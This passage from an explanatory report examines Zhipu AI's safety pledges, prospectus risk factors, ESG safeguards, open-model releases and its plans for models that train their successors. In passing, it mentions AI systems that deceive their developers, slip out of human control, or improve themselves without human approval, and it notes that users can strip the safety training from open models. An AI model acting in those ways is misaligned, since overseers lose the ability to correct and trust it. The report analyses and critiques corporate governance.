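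Zhang had presented GLM-4 as close to OpenAI's GPT-4 at its launch in January 2024, though a product launch is unlikely to offer a neutral comparison. The company made a bolder claim in August 2026, when it reported that its model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model came behind both on ExploitGym, another security test. Tang's January assessment of general ability and the company's August claim about one test could both be right.

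On the results call of 31 March 2026, managers said that Zhipu's approach was closer to Anthropic's than to that of companies competing on price, and that it had aimed at AGI from the start. Dolphin Research's English version of the call does not name the speakers, so these remarks cannot be treated as Zhang's personal view.

The clearest argument for open release comes from the company itself. In its interim results, Zhipu argued that outsiders cannot examine a model's safety unless the model is open, and that openness will not last unless models are safe. It also acknowledged a commercial motive, because free models spread widely and wide use brings feedback from real tasks. But it restricts its most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities to verified researchers and institutions, and since March it has explored selling access to closed models through overseas platforms.

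The case against open release is serious. Scientists at the 2026 IDAIS meeting in London warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A developer cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

### "Faith in AGI" and the company's formula

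In its 2025 results, Knowledge Atlas Technology called itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI" and said that its sole objective since 2019 had been to make machines think like humans. It also gave investors a formula:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. The "upper bound of intelligence" means the hardest work the model can do. The company gave neither term a unit, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula as it stands. In August, the company explained that a more capable model can take on more valuable tasks, which makes each token worth more, and that total value depends on how many tokens customers use. In effect, the formula multiplies price by quantity. Zhipu's average price for access through its programming interface roughly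 doubled between the start of 2026 and the August announcement, while token use on its platform rose more than fortyfold.

The formula fits poorly with Zhang's choice of AGI over profit and Tang's promise not to chase quick sales. Both men described AGI as worth pursuing before it makes money, whereas the company told shareholders how AGI would make money. These positions are compatible if better research eventually brings in more money, which the company says has happened. However, the formula has no term for harm. An accident would count only if it drove customers away, and a danger to people who are not customers would not count.

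In August the company also described AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, eventually able to produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. That is a much higher standard than surpassing people in one or several respects, so Zhang's remark about 2030 is not Zhipu's forecast for AGI.

### Self-training and the signed statements

As Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its meeting in Venice that September. The signatories warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this did not yet exist. They wrote that developers should make a "safety case" before releasing a model above a set level of capability, and that independent auditors should check it. A safety case is a quantitative argument strong enough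 to convince other scientists that the system is safe. The signatories also wrote that developers should show their governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing.

The limit on self-improvement is directly relevant to Zhipu's plans. The company uses "fully self-training" to mean that each GLM model will learn in practice environments built by the previous one. It calls this recursive self-improvement and says an early form already exists. GLM-5.3 helped engineers speed up the software that runs GLM models, and its successor is being trained in environments generated by GLM. The company says many engineers still take part, and its next step is to make building and checking environments more autonomous. It also promises that people will still make the final judgement on capabilities and risks, and that outside institutions will carry out their own evaluations.

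The Beijing signatories said no AI system should improve itself, or create another of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". Zhipu's present methods meet both conditions because its engineers approve the work and do much of it. Under its plan, they would still approve the work but do steadily less of it. The signatories did not define how much help is enough. On a strict reading, a model that built its successor while people only judged the results would cross the line Zhang endorsed, and Zhipu's stated goal is close to that.

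## What Zhipu disclosed about risk and AI safety

The statements that Zhang Peng and Tang Jie signed in 2024 had no legal force. Zhipu itself described its risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, dated 30 December 2025, and in its first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, which the board approved three months later.

A risk factor in a prospectus is a warning about harm to the company or its investors. Harm to anyone else is relevant only if it could hurt the company through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. If the prospectus omits a danger, people at Zhipu may still have been working on it. The omission is better evidence of what the company thought investors needed to know.

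Zhipu grouped its warnings under seven headings, from research and development to the share offering, and declined to estimate how likely each event was. For readers interested in safety, a more useful grouping is risks to the business, legal and political risks, and harm that the models could do.

### Losses, computing power and key people

Zhipu lost RMB2.36 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of RMB190.9 million, and was using up about RMB327 million of cash a month. It had RMB8.94 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of October, according to the draft prospectus of Knowledge Atlas Technology. That would have lasted about 27 months at the same rate, without money from the listing.

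Computing power bought from other companies rose from 17.3% of research and development spending in 2022 to 71.8% in the first half of 2025. The prospectus warns that computing power could run short or become more expensive, and that export controls might affect the suppliers. In its 2025 results, Knowledge Atlas Technology acknowledged that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026, within two months of the listing, but it presented this mainly as a sign of how much customers wanted its models.

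The company also warned that it might be unable to replace its "core scientists", and that their reputations could affect its own. It had no insurance against losing them. This warning matters more than usual because Tang, Zhipu's best-known scientist, is not on the board.

In a risk factor devoted to AGI, Zhipu warned that it might spend heavily on research and find that the goal was technically impossible, or that progress had stalled. In a separate warning about research spending, it described five stages in the development of large language models and said that it had built models and agents for the first three. It could not guarantee that it would reach the last two, which it called the "self-perception stage" and the "consciousness stage". Neither warning deals with what might go wrong if the research succeeded, which was the subject of a statement Tang had signed a year earlier.

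### Chinese rules

Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a service provider has the legal responsibilities of a content producer. It must also protect personal information and process its training data lawfully. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must apply for a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulators. Zhipu's chatbot was in the first group that regulators cleared for public release, in August 2023.

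Zhipu warned that regulators might not always consider its compliance measures sufficient. Some of its training data comes from outside vendors and public websites, and the company said it could not guarantee that it would filter or anonymise this material effectively, because of the limits of current technology. It also could not rule out that the authorities would one day class its online model platform as critical infrastructure, in which case purchases for the platform that might affect national security would need a government review.

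### The US Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology, or some foreign products that contain or derive from American technology. The department said the companies were advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* shortens this to "alleged military ties". That phrase could suggest contracts with the armed forces, which the department did not cite.

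Zhipu replied on WeChat that the decision to put it on the US Entity List had no factual basis. According to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, the company also said the effect on its business would be small because it already had all the core technology it needed. The South African news site TechCentral pointed out that earlier American controls already limited Zhipu's access to the most advanced chips. The Entity List therefore restricted Zhipu less than it would have restricted a company that could still buy them.

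Knowledge Atlas Technology repeated this position to investors, saying it had not relied on any item covered by the US export rules between 2022 and the middle of 2025. Its directors expected no serious effect in the near future, but they assumed that the United States would not widen the restrictions. Elsewhere in the prospectus, the company noted a bill in Congress that would restrict Chinese companies' use of American technology through cloud services. Such a law could badly affect a company that spends most of its research budget on outside computing if its suppliers use American chips.

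MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and to work with foreign partners. Overseas sales still rose from about RMB1.5 million in all of 2024 to RMB18.8 million in the first half of 2025, nearly all of it from Southeast Asia. These sums are small, and they can't show how many partners stayed away.

Because Zhipu was on the US Entity List, a separate US rule on investment in Chinese technology barred Americans from buying its shares before they traded publicly. The company therefore excluded Americans from its public offering, but they could buy shares once trading began. By July 2026 the company was offering new shares directly to large American institutions.

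### Harm that the models could do

Two risk factors deal with how the models might affect people. In one, about quality, the company said that poor data or faulty algorithms could lead to "inaccurate, sub-optimal, unfair or otherwise inappropriate outputs", and then to complaints, attention from regulators, cancelled contracts and legal claims. It also reported that GLM-4.5 had the second-lowest rate of invented answers in the world on one public leaderboard in September 2025.

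The other warning begins "Any flaws or misuse of AI technologies, whether actual or perceived". The company said that outsiders might use its technology for improper purposes, that people might sue over their privacy, and that "premature" use could turn the public against AI. It could not promise that its measures against misuse would always work.

Neither factor mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by AI systems, models that deceive their developers, or loss of human control. Zhang had signed a warning about all of these in March 2024. The misuse factor also leaves out open release, which can't be undone, although developers had downloaded Zhipu's open models more than 45 million times.

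The summary chapter of the draft prospectus lists twelve major risks, including constant change in the industry, competition and the size of the market, but not misuse. Lung and Yeung (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, a guide for lawyers, list eleven kinds of AI risk that a Hong Kong prospectus may need to cover. Zhipu's list includes several of these, such as regulation, intellectual property and competition, but omits safety and explainability (whether anyone can tell why a model gave a particular answer).

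A sentence on catastrophic misuse would have fitted in the prospectus, which also warned that 14 of the company's 18 leases were unregistered, for which the maximum fine was RMB10,000 each. There is still a reasonable defence of these omissions. The company's large losses or strong competitors could have ruined investors long before a rogue AI did, and a prospectus that dwelt on human extinction might have looked like boasting about the product.

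### Filters, reviews and red lines

Zhipu (2026) described its safeguards in much more detail in the ESG report, which has chapters on technology ethics and information security. Before training, staff remove harmful material and personal information from the data. They also give more weight to text from mainstream media, to steer the model towards "positive" values. The people who label training examples follow rules that reflect China's "core socialist values", and their work goes through two rounds of review.

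Once a model is in service, software filters check everything it produces against a list of more than 500,000 sensitive words, and people review the most sensitive cases. The model refuses some requests outright. An in-house team attacks the system to find weaknesses. Zhipu also monitors public reaction around the clock and has a three-level plan for incidents.

Much of this is meant to keep illegal or politically unwelcome text from the public, as Chinese law requires. The same filters can stop some dangerous requests, and the company lists false information, violent or terrorist content and cyberattacks among their targets. But a word list is a poor defence against an expert who asks for help with a pathogen in ordinary technical language. The report describes no test of whether the models could give such help.

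The filters also have limited reach. In 2025, 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue came from models installed on customers' own computers or private clouds, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. Zhipu may supply filters with those models, but it can't monitor their output as it does on its own service. People who download the open models can leave the filters out. In both cases, the remaining safeguard is the model's training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to shape how a model behaves. Users with the right skills can undo much of that training.

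Zhipu also set "red lines" for how people may use its technology. It rejects work on lethal autonomous weapons and on surveillance that violates citizens' privacy, and its user agreements ban illegal use. The red lines that Zhang signed in Beijing instead cover what the AI system itself does, whether on its own or by helping people, for instance to design weapons of mass destruction. Zhipu's limits don't rule out other military work, so they don't fully answer the American allegation.

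Data security gets the longest treatment, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Zhipu reported no data leaks or network security incidents in 2025. In November it rehearsed its response to leaks, tampering, break-ins and phishing. Its courses on data security and customer privacy had a total attendance of 32, at a company with more than 900 employees, although other training covered some of the same topics. Zhipu's AI management system is certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which means the company has procedures for managing AI but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

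### Who answers for safety

A science and technology ethics committee writes Zhipu's ethics rules and reviews its models during development and again before launch. China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, call for at least seven members on such a committee, including experts in ethics and law and someone from outside the organisation. Zhipu did not name the committee's members, so readers can't tell whether the people who build the models also decide whether they pass review. The company also did not report how many models the committee had reviewed, or whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed one.

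A separate security compliance committee has a director, a deputy and three working groups, which cover information security, data security and personal information. Zhipu did not name the people in these roles either.

The board takes final responsibility for ESG matters, and the company treats "technology ethics and AI safety" as one of 22 important topics. Three directors sit on the board's ESG and strategy committee, which studies major ESG risks and advises the board. The report doesn't name them, and it shows no reporting line from the ethics committee to this one. The company was still planning a general ESG policy and a working group to connect the directors with the staff.

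Responsibility can therefore be traced to named people only through their general roles. All nine directors are responsible for the policy. Liu Debing, as chairman, must check that managers carry out the board's decisions, and Zhang Peng, as chief executive, runs the organisation that applies the safeguards. No director has a published duty to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### The promises of 2024

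At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the first sixteen to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to define the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they would keep their models below those levels. They agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not do so. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

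The ESG report came out more than a year after that deadline and doesn't mention the commitments. The table compares the main promises with what the report contains.

| Seoul promise | Closest disclosure in the ESG report |
|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before release | Ethics review before launch, with no results |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| Explain what happens if a model crosses a threshold | None; the incident plan covers problems in service |
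| Assign responsibility inside the company | The board and several committees, with no members named |
| Explain how outsiders help to assess the risks | Certificates for management systems, but no outside tests of models |

Zhipu does not appear to have published a framework elsewhere before it listed, more than ten months after the Seoul deadline. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, found twelve companies with such policies in its December 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Zhipu was not among them. Several other signatories also missed the deadline.

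Zhipu's technical paper on GLM-4.5 includes scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and illegal activity. A good score shows that a model can recognise harmful conduct, but not that it would refuse to help with it. A model that knew a great deal about making weapons could score just as well.

The cybersecurity test results that the company published in August 2026 are closer to the evidence a risk threshold would need. The company also restricted its most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities to verified users, which suggests that somebody there considered them too dangerous for general release. Publishing the rule behind that decision would help the company keep its Seoul promise.

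Zhipu did better on the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024. Companies that sign them agree to set up teams to manage risk, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be open about their safety practices, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. The commitments don't require numerical thresholds. The ESG report contains evidence that Zhipu had risk teams, had in-house testers attack its models, and protected its data. Zhipu was weakest on openness, as it published no figure for how often its models produced harmful answers.

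Outside reviewers have given Zhipu low marks on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The experts use public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Zhipu received an F in July 2025 and a D that December, about a month before it listed. The best grade for any company in December was a C+.

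The index rewards disclosure, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly. Zhipu's better grade in December may partly reflect what it chose to reveal. This is a limitation of the index, but hardly unfair to Zhipu, which had promised in Seoul to publish.
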